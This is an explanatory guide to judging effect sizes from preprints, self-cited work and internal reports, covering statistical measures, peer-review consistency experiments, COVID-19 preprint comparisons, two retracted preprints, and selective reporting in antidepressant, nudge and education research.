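# How to weigh effect sizes from preprints, self-cited literatures and internal reports

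## What an effect size says and what peer review checks

An effect size measures how large a difference or association is, rather than whether one exists. Examples include how far a drug lowers blood pressure, how much a teaching method raises test scores, and how many fewer failures a product has after a change. Each is an estimate, and its credibility depends on who produced it, what they left out and who checked it. Most readers look for peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a manuscript and advise a journal or conference whether to publish it. Many effect sizes reach the public without peer review, in preprints and company reports. Others come from reviewed papers that rely mostly on their authors' own earlier work.

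### Ways to state a difference

If a company revises a product and the share of tests that the product fails falls from 10% to 5%, the company can correctly describe the result in several ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | one rate minus the other | 10 − 5 = 5 points |
| Relative reduction | the difference divided by the starting rate | 5 / 10 = 50% |
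| Odds ratio | odds of failure after the change divided by odds before it | (5/95) / (10/90) = 0.47 |
| Log response ratio | natural logarithm of the new rate (or average) divided by the old | ln(5/10) = −0.69 |

"Failures cut in half" sounds like a larger achievement than "five points fewer failures", and it leaves out the starting rate. A fall from 1% to 0.5% is also a 50% reduction, but it spares the user one failure in 200 tests, whereas the fall from 10% to 5% spares one in 20. The relative change also depends on which outcome the company counts. Passes rise from 90% to 95%, a relative increase of only 5.6%. Switching outcomes only inverts the odds ratio. The odds of passing rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a ratio of 2.11, which is the inverse of the 0.47 for failing. A ratio of 2.11 does not mean "twice as likely to pass", since 95% is not twice 90%. A reader can calculate every measure in the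 table from the two rates, but cannot recover the rates from a ratio alone.

When the outcome is a score rather than a rate, researchers often use the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If one group averages 64 points and the other 60, the standardised difference is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 10 and 0.2 with a standard deviation of 20. Dividing by the spread makes it possible to compare studies that used different scales, but the same four-point difference yields a larger value when participants' scores vary unusually little. The log response ratio suits positive quantities such as weights or counts. On this measure, a doubling and a halving are equally large, at +0.69 and −0.69.

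### Sampling error

All these figures come from samples, and a different sample would have given different figures. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the value it estimates because of sampling alone. Suppose the company ran 200 tests on each version and counted 20 failures (10%) for the first and 10 (5%) for the second. The standard error of the five-point difference is the square root of (0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 2.6 percentage points.

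A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors (1.96) on either side of the estimate, here from −0.1 to 10.1 points. If many teams repeated the experiment and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference, which usually means that the 95% interval excludes zero. The company's interval just includes zero, so its result is not significant. The revision may still have had an effect, because the data are about as compatible with a ten-point improvement as with none. With 1,000 tests per version and the same failure rates, the standard error would shrink to 1.2 points and the interval would run from 2.7 to 7.3 points.

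Power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. If the true difference is five points, 200 tests per version give a power of about 48%, and 1,000 tests give about 99%. Low power also biases the significant results. In the smaller study, only estimates above roughly five points reach significance, so those estimates overstate the true difference on average.

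These quantities account only for sampling error. The interval would be just as narrow if a faulty scoring script had counted failures as passes, or if the company had run the comparison six times and published the best attempt.

### Kinds of source

A preprint is a complete manuscript that its authors make public before or without peer review. In an internal report, an organisation reports its own tests without review by a journal or conference, as an AI developer does in the system card it publishes with a model. Grey literature is the wider term for studies available outside journals, such as theses, agency files and company reports.

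Those terms describe how a document reached its readers, while self-citation concerns who produced the evidence. Self-citation means citing a work that shares at least one author with the citing work. In a self-cited literature, the support for a claim comes mostly from its authors' own earlier publications. Every paper in such a literature may have passed peer review. The categories overlap, e.g. when a company's researchers post a preprint that relies on the company's previous reports.

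### What reviewers see

Reviewers normally work from the manuscript and do not see the raw data, unreported analyses or abandoned studies. Practice varies between fields, and some journals and conferences ask for data or code, but reviewers may not be required to open the files.

Machine learning offers unusually direct evidence of what peer review checks, because its conferences publish their instructions to reviewers and have run experiments on their own reviewing. In computer science, conferences largely fill the role that journals fill in other fields. Reviewers read full papers, and the conference version is usually the final publication. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) told its 2026 reviewers to consider whether the experiments were well designed and whether the results supported the claims, which might involve verifying proofs. It expected them to read the entire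 body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices, according to the policy text in Kim, Deng and colleagues' *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Reviewers also rated their own confidence on a five-point scale, and the descriptions of the three lower points include the sentence "Math/other details were not carefully checked." No item on the main review form requires authors or reviewers to list experiments the paper leaves out.

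NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, has similar rules. Reviewers in its 2026 datasets track need not read the supplementary material, and reviewers of theoretical papers are not expected to verify every line of a proof. These limits are reasonable for volunteers, but they mean that acceptance is better evidence that reviewers read the argument than that they checked the numbers.

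Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on the language model GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and the journal TMLR. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 objective mistakes per paper, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. The researchers inspected 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%), and in a separate trial the checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes they had planted, so the average probably includes some false flags and omits some real mistakes. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the checker marked at least one as potentially substantive in 24% of the ICLR papers,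 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. Review does lead authors to revise their numbers, and Malički, Jerončić and colleagues, in *Differences Between Manuscript Versions*, found that numerical results change far more often than conclusions.

Missing information is harder to spot than wrong information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Seven errors are few, and he tested AI systems rather than people, but the difficulty seems general, because a reader can check a wrong number against the rest of the paper but can't do that with a missing one.

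Checking is much easier when an outside record exists. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR programme chairs, 2026) describes how the chairs ran the references in submissions against bibliographic databases, had people confirm each flag, and rejected papers that cited nonexistent works. Reviewers have no such database of the analyses that a team tried and dropped.

### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

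The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how much the verdict on a paper depends on who reviews it. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but divided the area chairs (the senior reviewers who oversee each paper) by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

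Two committees choosing papers at random, at the conference's usual acceptance rate of 23.5%, would have disagreed on about 36% of papers, so the actual committees did better than chance, but not by much. Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores. After correcting for reviewers who were generally generous or harsh, they found that about half of the remaining variation reflected reviewers' shared view of a paper's quality, and half reflected individual opinion. Among accepted papers, scores had no detectable relation to citation counts seven years later, but rejected papers with lower scores did receive fewer citations. They interpret this to mean that the 2014 process was good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, however, and don't show whether a reported number is right.

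Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 on a larger scale. Two committees each reviewed the same 882 papers and disagreed on 203 (23.0%). One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common, so a different committee would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. If the committees had chosen at random at those acceptance rates, they would have disagreed on about 35% of papers. The drop from 25.9% in 2014 to 23.0% in 2021 is not evidence of improvement, because the 95% confidence interval for 2021 (20.2% to 25.8%) lies entirely within the one for 2014 (19.2% to 32.6%).

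No conference appears to have repeated the full design since, and the newer evidence is less direct. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate a second committee for each paper, and estimated disagreement at 20–25%, with no robust trend over that period. This is an exploratory preprint by a single researcher, and its method underestimates disagreement. It gave 21.9% for the closest match to the 2021 experiment, in which the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) offers a cruder comparison, based on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent human reviewers in effect agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

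In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the 2021 reviews into separate criticisms. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the distinct issues that a long succession of further reviewers would eventually raise. Only about a third of one committee's points also came up in the other committee, and 18% of the criticisms that a reader could check against the paper were wrong. A language model made these judgements using final versions that may include material added after the reviews, so the 18% figure in particular may be too high. Still, the low overlap helps to explain the split decisions. Two competent reviewers of the same paper often look at different things, so whether anyone examines the calculation behind a particular effect size is partly luck.

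AI assistance has not obviously changed this. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to either a ban on language models or a policy that allowed limited help. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and scores barely differed. But 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey admitted to using a language model anyway, so the trial measured the effect of the policy, not of the tools.

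The committees in the consistency experiments were deciding whether to accept a paper, a judgement that includes novelty and importance, so two committees can agree on a paper whose central effect size is wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would be perfectly consistent while judging nothing of value.

A reader who knows a paper's review status therefore still has to ask whether the result was selected, whether it was measured correctly, and whether investigators who share neither people nor data with the original team have also found it. Reviewers judge what the authors submit and cannot count the comparisons that the authors ran and dropped. They can object to a method as described, but they have no general duty to rerun it. A second committee that reads the same manuscript adds another opinion but no new data.

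## Decide how far to discount a preprint

If reviewers seldom recalculate results, a preprint's effect sizes should change little by the time a journal publishes it. Researchers have tested this mainly on COVID-19 studies, because hundreds of clinical results appeared online during the pandemic months before journals published them. Some researchers compare a preprint with the journal version of the same study. Others compare preprint trials with published trials of the same treatments, and a few examine how preprints that reach a journal differ from those that never do. Most of the evidence comes from comparing preprints with their own journal versions, but someone reading a new preprint can't know whether it will ever be published.

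### A preprint and its own journal version

In *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024) compared the figures for five outcomes, including death and serious adverse events, in the preprint and journal versions of 109 randomised trials of COVID-19 drugs. In 81 trials everything matched. Nine trials had a small change in at least one effect estimate because the number of patients or events had changed, and in one trial the effect reversed direction. The journal version added an outcome in 14 trials and dropped one in six. No result changed in statistical significance and no conclusion changed, so the reversed effect was presumably not significant in either version.

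An earlier comparison seems to contradict this, but it counted far more things as a change. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) used the same database and found changes in 36 of 66 pairs (55%). It counted any numerical difference in an effect size or event rate, for any outcome (25 pairs), and a change in the abstract's conclusion (19 pairs). The most common change to a conclusion was only an added note of uncertainty about a positive finding. The paper also applied a stricter test, which required an estimate to move by at least 10% or a p-value to cross 0.05. Of the 139 studies with more than one version of any kind, including successive preprints, 29 (21%) met it. The sample also included observational studies and analyses of lockdowns, while Davidson's team kept to drug trials.

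The two teams also treated unfinished trials differently. Davidson and colleagues excluded 13 trials whose preprint gave an interim analysis, done before the trial had ended, and whose article gave the final one. If they had included these trials and all 13 estimates had changed, the share of trials with a changed estimate would have been 18% instead of 8%. Oikonomidi and colleagues kept such cases, and in a third of the comparisons where results changed, the sample size had changed too. The first preprint of one trial, ELACOI, covered 44 participants, and 24% of those who took the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir had adverse events. Nothing in the first version indicated that its results were preliminary. Three weeks later, a new version covered 86 participants and the figure was 35%. Both figures may have been accurate at the time.

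The size of the changes between preprint and journal article matters more than their number. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found some difference in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions in 65 of 119 pairs of preprints and journal articles. The main result differed in 33 pairs, and in 17 of those the authors had changed their statistical method. But where the altered results were odds ratios, the median ratio of the journal figure to the preprint figure was 1.01, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 1.00 and 1.04. A preprint odds ratio of 0.70 would typically have become 0.71. Only two conclusions changed. In one trial, a new analysis turned a negative result positive. In the other, the authors found errors in their statistics, withdrew the preprint and later published a negative result.

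Changes are somewhat larger outside treatment trials. *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* (Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues, 2023) found that the main effect estimate differed between preprint and article in 27 of 161 pairs (16.8%), and by more than 25% in seven. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 biomedical preprints with the published versions. A main conclusion had a major change in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others, though only one paper contradicted its earlier version. Collection ended in April 2020, when journals had published only about 4% of the COVID-19 preprints and 3% of the others, so the sample consists of the papers that were published fastest.

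The largest comparison of preprints with their journal versions, reported in Nature's *Think preprints are unreliable* in July 2026, is itself a preprint. The neuroscientist Ruslan Rust and his co-authors used a language model to compare 72,644 biomedical abstracts on the server bioRxiv with their journal versions. The main claim was unchanged in 39.8% of pairs, slightly revised in 50.0% and substantially revised in 10.2%. The model's ratings agreed with those of human raters almost as well as the human raters agreed with one another, but two researchers who reviewed the manuscript publicly on the site PREreview found weaknesses in the method. One pointed out that the model was apparently given both abstracts when it selected claims to compare, so it might have missed claims that appeared in only one version and made the versions look more alike than they are. The other noted that in a validation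 sample the model detected a shift in how cautiously a claim was phrased in 25.5% of pairs, against 11.1% for the human raters. That casts doubt on the study's finding that claims became more cautious twice as often as they became more confident.

An abstract is also a poor place to look for changes in effect sizes, because a sentence like "The drug reduced symptoms" can stay the same while the reduction shrinks by a third. The study's other main result was that papers first posted as preprints are retracted at about half the rate of other papers, but this may be because researchers who are willing to post early are more careful to begin with.

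Health research dominates this literature. Of the 67 studies that Malički and colleagues pooled, 43 covered only health and four covered only the physical sciences. In 2026, Zoghbi, Ali and colleagues published a scoping review (a survey of which studies exist on a question) that covers only health, *Comparison of preprints and their corresponding peer-reviewed publications in the health field*.

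If a preprint and its published version report the same figure, the figure may have been right, or the reviewers may have failed to correct a wrong one. Comparing the versions can't show which, because both normally rest on the same data. In her doctoral thesis, Davidson (2024) cites evidence that peer review is weak at detecting fabricated data. Changes between versions are no easier to interpret, since authors may be responding to a journal's reviewers, responding to readers of the preprint or revising on their own initiative.

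### Preprint trials and other published trials

Davidson's group also compared preprint trials with different trials that had already passed review, according to a summary by CRESS, the team's research centre in Paris. The researchers took 37 meta-analyses, each combining several trials of the same question, which together included 44 preprint trials and 70 published ones. They divided the odds ratio from the preprint trials by the odds ratio from the published trials and pooled the results across the meta-analyses. The pooled ratio of odds ratios was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.09), where a value below 1 means that the preprints showed larger treatment effects.

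Suppose the published trials of a drug give an odds ratio for death of 0.80, a 20% reduction in the odds.

| Ratio of odds ratios | Odds ratio in the preprint trials | Reduction in the odds of death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (lower end of the interval) | 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57 | 43% |
| 0.88 (estimate) | 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70 | 30% |
| 1.00 (no difference) | 0.80 | 20% |
| 1.09 (upper end of the interval) | 0.80 × 1.09 = 0.87 | 13% |

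The interval includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant, and CRESS reports no compelling evidence of a difference. That is a weaker claim than "preprints and published trials give the same answer", because the data are about equally compatible with perfect agreement and with preprints that exaggerate a 20% reduction into a 38% reduction (a ratio of about 0.77).

To show that the two kinds of trial agree, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference they could tolerate, then obtain an interval entirely within that margin. With a tolerance of about 10% either way, the interval would have to lie between 0.91 and 1.10. The upper end of the actual interval is within that range, but the lower end is far below it. Getting a narrow enough interval would take roughly five times as much data, even if the estimate were exactly 1.

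Even a clear difference between preprint and published trials wouldn't have isolated the effect of peer review, because preprint trials may also be smaller or less carefully run. Davidson's group recommends judging each preprint trial by its own risk of bias and how completely it is reported.

### Preprints that never reach a journal

Matched pairs leave out the many preprints that have no journal version. Sommer and colleagues followed 329 preprints on disease prevention and found that 161 (48.9%) reached a journal within 12 months. Seven of the 161 had a major change in the main estimate. Nobody knows how many of the other 168 would have had one after review. The rate for the whole set could be anywhere from 2% (7 of 329, if none would have) to 53% (175 of 329, if all would have). Both extremes are implausible, but the matched pairs can't show where in that range the true rate falls.

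Whether a preprint is unpublished also depends on when you check. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* found that 77.0% of 1,399 preprints posted on the medical server medRxiv in September 2020 had appeared in a journal two years later. It is normal for a four-month-old preprint to have no journal version, but after two years or more, the lack of one is some reason to discount its results.

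Bai and colleagues found that, at any given time, trials with more than 1,000 participants were about 2.2 times as likely to be published as those with 200 or fewer, and trials at low risk of bias were about three times as likely as those at high risk. Trials with positive results were not clearly more likely to be published. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* found that 57 preprints that later reached a journal scored an average of 68.8 for completeness of reporting, against 61.1 for 19 that did not. Complete reporting doesn't guarantee accurate results, but both studies suggest that preprints without a journal version are weaker on average than the ones in the matched pairs.

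Preprints often go unpublished for mundane reasons. Sommer and colleagues surveyed 152 authors whose preprints had not been published and received only 12 usable replies. Seven cited rejection by at least one journal, and three cited lack of time. The reasons journals gave for rejection included lack of novelty and too few figures or tables, neither of which makes an effect size wrong. A trial's size and risk of bias are better guides to how far to discount its result than its publication status is, and readers can assess both from the preprint.

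### Two preprints that collapsed

In November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and colleagues posted a preprint on the server Research Square, reporting that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, had cut COVID-19 deaths by roughly 90%. Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, gained access to the preprint's data file. He and other researchers found patients who had died before the trial's stated start and blocks of patient records that repeated almost exactly. Research Square withdrew the preprint in July 2021.

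By then, at least two meta-analyses had included the trial. Bryant and colleagues had pooled 15 trials and estimated a 62% reduction in deaths, based on a risk ratio (the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it) of 0.38, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.73. When they removed the Elgazzar trial, the estimated reduction fell to 49% (risk ratio 0.51, interval 0.27 to 0.95), and the upper end of the interval moved close to no effect. Hill and colleagues retracted their analysis, which had reported a 56% reduction. In the revised version, the survival benefit depended on trials with a high risk of bias or possible fraud. Removing one bad preprint was not enough, because several of the remaining trials were also unreliable.

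Ordinary peer review would probably not have caught the repeated records, since reviewers rarely open data files. But they might have noticed copied text, or asked why the effect was so much larger than that of any established treatment. Either could have led an editor to request the data.

The second case comes from economics. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on the preprint server arXiv. He reported that a large, unnamed American company had introduced an AI tool in random order among 1,018 of its scientists, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two prominent MIT economists praised the work. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin or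 validity of the data and asked for the paper to be removed from arXiv. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its findings, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong.

Toner-Rodgers had already submitted this paper to a leading journal, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which might eventually have rejected it. The doubts that discredited it, however, came from a computer scientist with experience in materials science, who questioned whether the laboratory and tool could exist as described. Economists reviewing the manuscript could have judged its statistical design, which looked strong. They could not have confirmed that the experiment took place, because the company was unnamed. A reviewer from materials science might have raised the same doubts, but an economics journal would not necessarily have chosen one.

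A percentage discount would not have helped in either case. Dividing by 0.88, the central estimate from the comparison of preprint and published trials, changes an odds ratio of 0.10 to only 0.11. The averages support little or no automatic reduction in a preprint's reported figure, and the failures are too extreme for a small reduction to matter. It is more sensible to limit how much one relies on the figure until someone has confirmed that the data exist and match the paper.

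Waiting for journal publication can delay the use of sound results. The median delay in Bai and colleagues' sample was 186 days, and doctors adopted dexamethasone for COVID-19 on the basis of a preprint from the British RECOVERY trial, before the journal article appeared. But Davidson and colleagues also describe two small, biased preprints that claimed smoking protected against the disease. After wide media coverage, purchases of nicotine products surged in some countries. A preprint of a large, registered trial by a known group deserves a smaller discount than a preprint of a small observational study.

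### Machine learning

The biomedical percentages should not be applied to machine learning. Brierley and colleagues cite Klein and colleagues, who compared arXiv and bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and concluded that papers change "very little". But Klein's team measured how similar the texts were. As Brierley and colleagues point out, moving a single decimal point can change a conclusion, and it would barely affect the measured similarity.

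The timing also differs in machine learning, where authors often post a paper when they submit it to a conference or after its acceptance, and may replace the file once reviews arrive. The version on arXiv may already contain the response to reviewers, so a fair comparison would have to start from the first posted version. Non-publication is also weaker evidence against a preprint in this field, because a different committee might have accepted it, as the NeurIPS experiments showed.

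Selective reporting is probably a bigger problem in machine learning than in drug trials. A clinical trial is slow and expensive, and its investigators usually have to name their main outcome in a public registry. A machine-learning team can run an experiment many times with different settings or test sets and seldom has to register any of it. If the team reports only the best run, the preprint and the conference paper will give the same overstated effect. But if the team releases its code and the test set is public, an outsider can rerun the experiment in days, which nobody can do with a trial.

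### Checks before using the figure

The version history is worth checking first because it takes only a minute. Preprint servers generally keep earlier versions, and if the main estimate changed between them, the change needs an explanation. A search for a journal article by title and author is also worthwhile, because servers don't link to every published version. Oikonomidi and colleagues found 61 medRxiv preprints with a journal version, but medRxiv displayed the link for only 26 of them. A withdrawal notice may appear only on the server's current page, not on a saved or shared copy.

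The next question is whether the analysis is interim or final. The preprint may omit this, as ELACOI did, but the planned sample size is usually in the registry or protocol. If a trial planned for 400 participants and the preprint covers 180, the estimate is likely to change. It may also be too high, particularly if the researchers chose to report then because the results looked good.

For a clinical trial, the registry entry also shows which outcome the investigators named as primary and when they named it. The date matters because investigators who register a trial after it has begun could already have seen some results. In Davidson and colleagues' sample, 25 of the 109 trials were registered late in this way. Discrepancies between registry entries and reports are common and don't in themselves indicate misconduct. In her thesis, Davidson compared registry results with the final reports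 of 117 COVID-19 trials. The primary outcome data agreed in 68%, but all the outcomes she examined agreed in only 12%. The second figure is lower partly because she looked for outcomes chosen by a review team, which the trials had not necessarily set out to report. A primary outcome that differs from the registered one, with no explanation in the preprint, is a much stronger reason to distrust the effect size than a missing secondary outcome.

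Access to the data would have been the most important check for ivermectin. Oikonomidi and colleagues examined 556 COVID-19 studies and found that 19% had a public dataset and another 33% offered the data on request. A reader can test such an offer by sending an email. With the data, even someone without specialist training can count the participants, look for repeated rows and impossible dates, and recalculate the headline difference from the raw outcomes. If the data are confidential, someone outside the team should at least be able to confirm where they came from. In the materials-discovery case, that would have meant a named contact at the company.

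## Ask who selected the results in an internal report

A reader of a preprint has to worry about whether the data exist and match the paper. The tests in an internal report usually took place, but the organisation may have run others and left them out. Researchers in medicine, public policy and education have compared company and agency files with the published literature, and studies paid for by a product's maker with independent ones. Unreviewed results are sometimes smaller than published ones and sometimes larger, so a reader can't tell from the lack of peer review which way to adjust a figure. Knowing who chose the results and what they stood to gain is more useful.

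### Smaller effects in complete files

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its Phase II and III trials, which test whether the drug works. The FDA receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company can't later hide the trial or switch its main outcome. FDA staff examine the results, but no journal reviews them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's records with the journal articles about the same trials.

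Their first comparison, published in 2008, covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with 12,564 patients. The standardised mean difference between drug and placebo was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA files, so the journals overstated the benefit by about a third. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the FDA figure was 10% below the published one for fluoxetine but 41% below it for nefazodone. The 2022 follow-up added 30 trials of four newer drugs, with 13,747 patients. In these trials, the difference between drug and placebo was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.36) in the journals and 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) in the FDA files. Because both figures come from the same trials, Turner and colleagues didn't formally test the gap between them, and the overlap between the intervals doesn't show that the gap is due to chance.

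Most of the gap comes from whether and how the failed trials were published. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 newer trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared as negative and six never appeared. The company behind desvenlafaxine published the remaining two in a single article, which did not use the planned method for handling dropouts and reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the results in the FDA files, they got a non-significant effect of 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.28). Reporting was worse for the older drugs, with only 11% of negative trials reported as negative.

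The follow-up also shows how a reader can lose the benefit of a complete file. The FDA approves doses that succeeded in trials, so restricting an analysis to unambiguously approved doses tends to exclude failed trials. When the researchers applied this restriction, both sources gave the same effect size, 0.33. For vilazodone, it removed every unpublished trial and left only the two successful ones that the journals had already reported.

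Government "nudge units" provide a second complete record. A nudge tries to influence what people do by making a small change to how they encounter a choice, such as sending a reminder letter or simplifying a form. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) gathered 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. In a comparison sample of academic journal articles, nudges raised take-up of the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' trials, the average was 1.4 points, about a sixth as large.

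The record was nearly complete. For one nudge, the unit reported only that the result was not significant, so DellaVigna and Linos entered the effect as zero. For two others, they read the estimate off a chart. They also asked people to predict the nudge units' results. Most forecasters guessed too high, but practitioners who worked with nudges were almost exactly right, presumably because they had seen the trials that failed.

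Researchers have also checked how leaving grey literature out affects a review. *Expediting systematic reviews* (Ganann, Ciliska and Thomas, 2010) lists two such studies in medicine. McAuley and colleagues (2000) found that published trials showed effects 15% larger on average than grey-literature trials (95% confidence interval 4% to 28%), and Hopewell and colleagues (2007) found them 9% larger (3% to 16%). The gap appears to be much wider in education. Cheung and Slavin (2016) analysed 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes and found effects roughly twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents, according to the abstracts in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021).

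These comparisons may miss the worst results, though, because grey literature includes only the unpublished studies that somebody wrote up and a searcher found. Grey-literature trials may also be less well run than published ones, which could explain some of the gap.

### Larger effects when the developer pays

The opposite pattern appears in the What Works Clearinghouse, an archive of education studies that the US Department of Education set up to help schools choose products. It includes both unpublished reports and journal articles, which its reviewers screen for quality. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations that a programme's developer had conducted or funded with evaluations by independent researchers. Within the same programme, effects were 1.7 times as large in the developers'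 studies. If independent researchers found that a reading programme raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations, the effect in the developer's study would typically be 0.17.

The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* gives more detail from a 2019 draft, which covered 96 independent and 73 developer studies. Only 18 programmes had both kinds, and for those the developers' advantage in the draft was 80% rather than 70%. Neither account gives a confidence interval, and with so few programmes the true ratio could be well above or below 1.7. Wolf often had to contact researchers to find out who had paid for a study, because the reports didn't always disclose it.

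Medical researchers have studied industry funding for decades. Lundh and colleagues' *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored with other studies of drugs and medical devices. It was published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

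These ratios compare how often results were favourable, not how large the effects were. If 50% of independent studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would imply that about 64% of industry studies did, not that they found a 27% larger benefit. Nineteen of the papers compared effect sizes, but they reported them too differently for Lundh and colleagues to pool, and the results were mixed. A reader therefore can't use this review to set a standard reduction for effect sizes from industry-sponsored studies.

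The pattern persists in prominent recent research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of trials with mixed funding. The odds ratio of 2.9 (1.5 to 5.4) makes this 12-point difference sound bigger than it is.

### Obligation and choice

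The antidepressant comparison is the most informative of these because the same companies, with the same financial interest, ran the same trials in both columns. They had to show the FDA everything, but could choose what to send to journals and how to present it. Peer review did not remove the resulting bias, since the inflated figures passed it. Nudge units also have a stake, because they exist to show that nudges are worth paying for, yet their complete records still show small effects.

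With a complete internal record, someone outside the team can find out which tests were run and see all their results. The best evidence of completeness is a list of tests made before anyone knew the results. In a selected record, the author sees the results and then chooses which tests to report. The two can look the same, since both may carry an organisation's logo and contain a long table of figures.

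The distinction also applies to independent research. Wolf and colleagues point out that a government or foundation that funds an evaluation usually expects a report even if the programme failed. A developer, however, can decline to release one. According to The Hechinger Report, Wolf suspects that some developers relabel an unsuccessful trial as a pilot and then shelve it. In *A framework for learning from null results*, Jacob writes that studies commissioned by government agencies have no file-drawer problem (unwelcome results going unpublished), but that the wider collection in the What Works Clearinghouse probably has one.

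Academics with nothing to sell also leave studies unwritten, but not always because the results were disappointing. Bergman and Chowanajin (2026), in *Characterizing the File Drawer*, searched registries and funders' records for trials of text messages, calls and apps that help parents support their children's schooling. Of the 82 trials they found, 24 had no write-up of any kind. For test scores, they estimate that researchers wrote up 87% of significant results and 75% of insignificant ones.

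That distorts the picture only a little. If half of 100 trials had significant results, researchers would write up about 44 significant and 38 insignificant results at those rates, so significant results would make up 54% of the literature instead of 50%. At the reporting rates for the older antidepressants (nearly all positive trials and 11% of negative ones), the accurately reported trials would include about 50 positive and 6 negative results, or 90% positive. Missing studies are a warning sign, but they distort the literature much more when their absence depends on what they found. Bergman and Chowanajin's paper is a recent discussion paper, and some of the 24 trials may still appear.

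### Sample size, stronger programmes and easier tests

These gaps may have causes other than selection, but differences in sample size don't fully explain them. Small studies tend to report larger effects, and Cheung and Slavin found that small education trials had effects about twice as large as big ones. If developers run smaller trials, the apparent effect of who paid could be an effect of size. But the developers' advantage remained after Wolf and colleagues adjusted for sample size and other study features. Sample size can't explain the antidepressant gap, because the journal and FDA figures for a trial describe the same patients.

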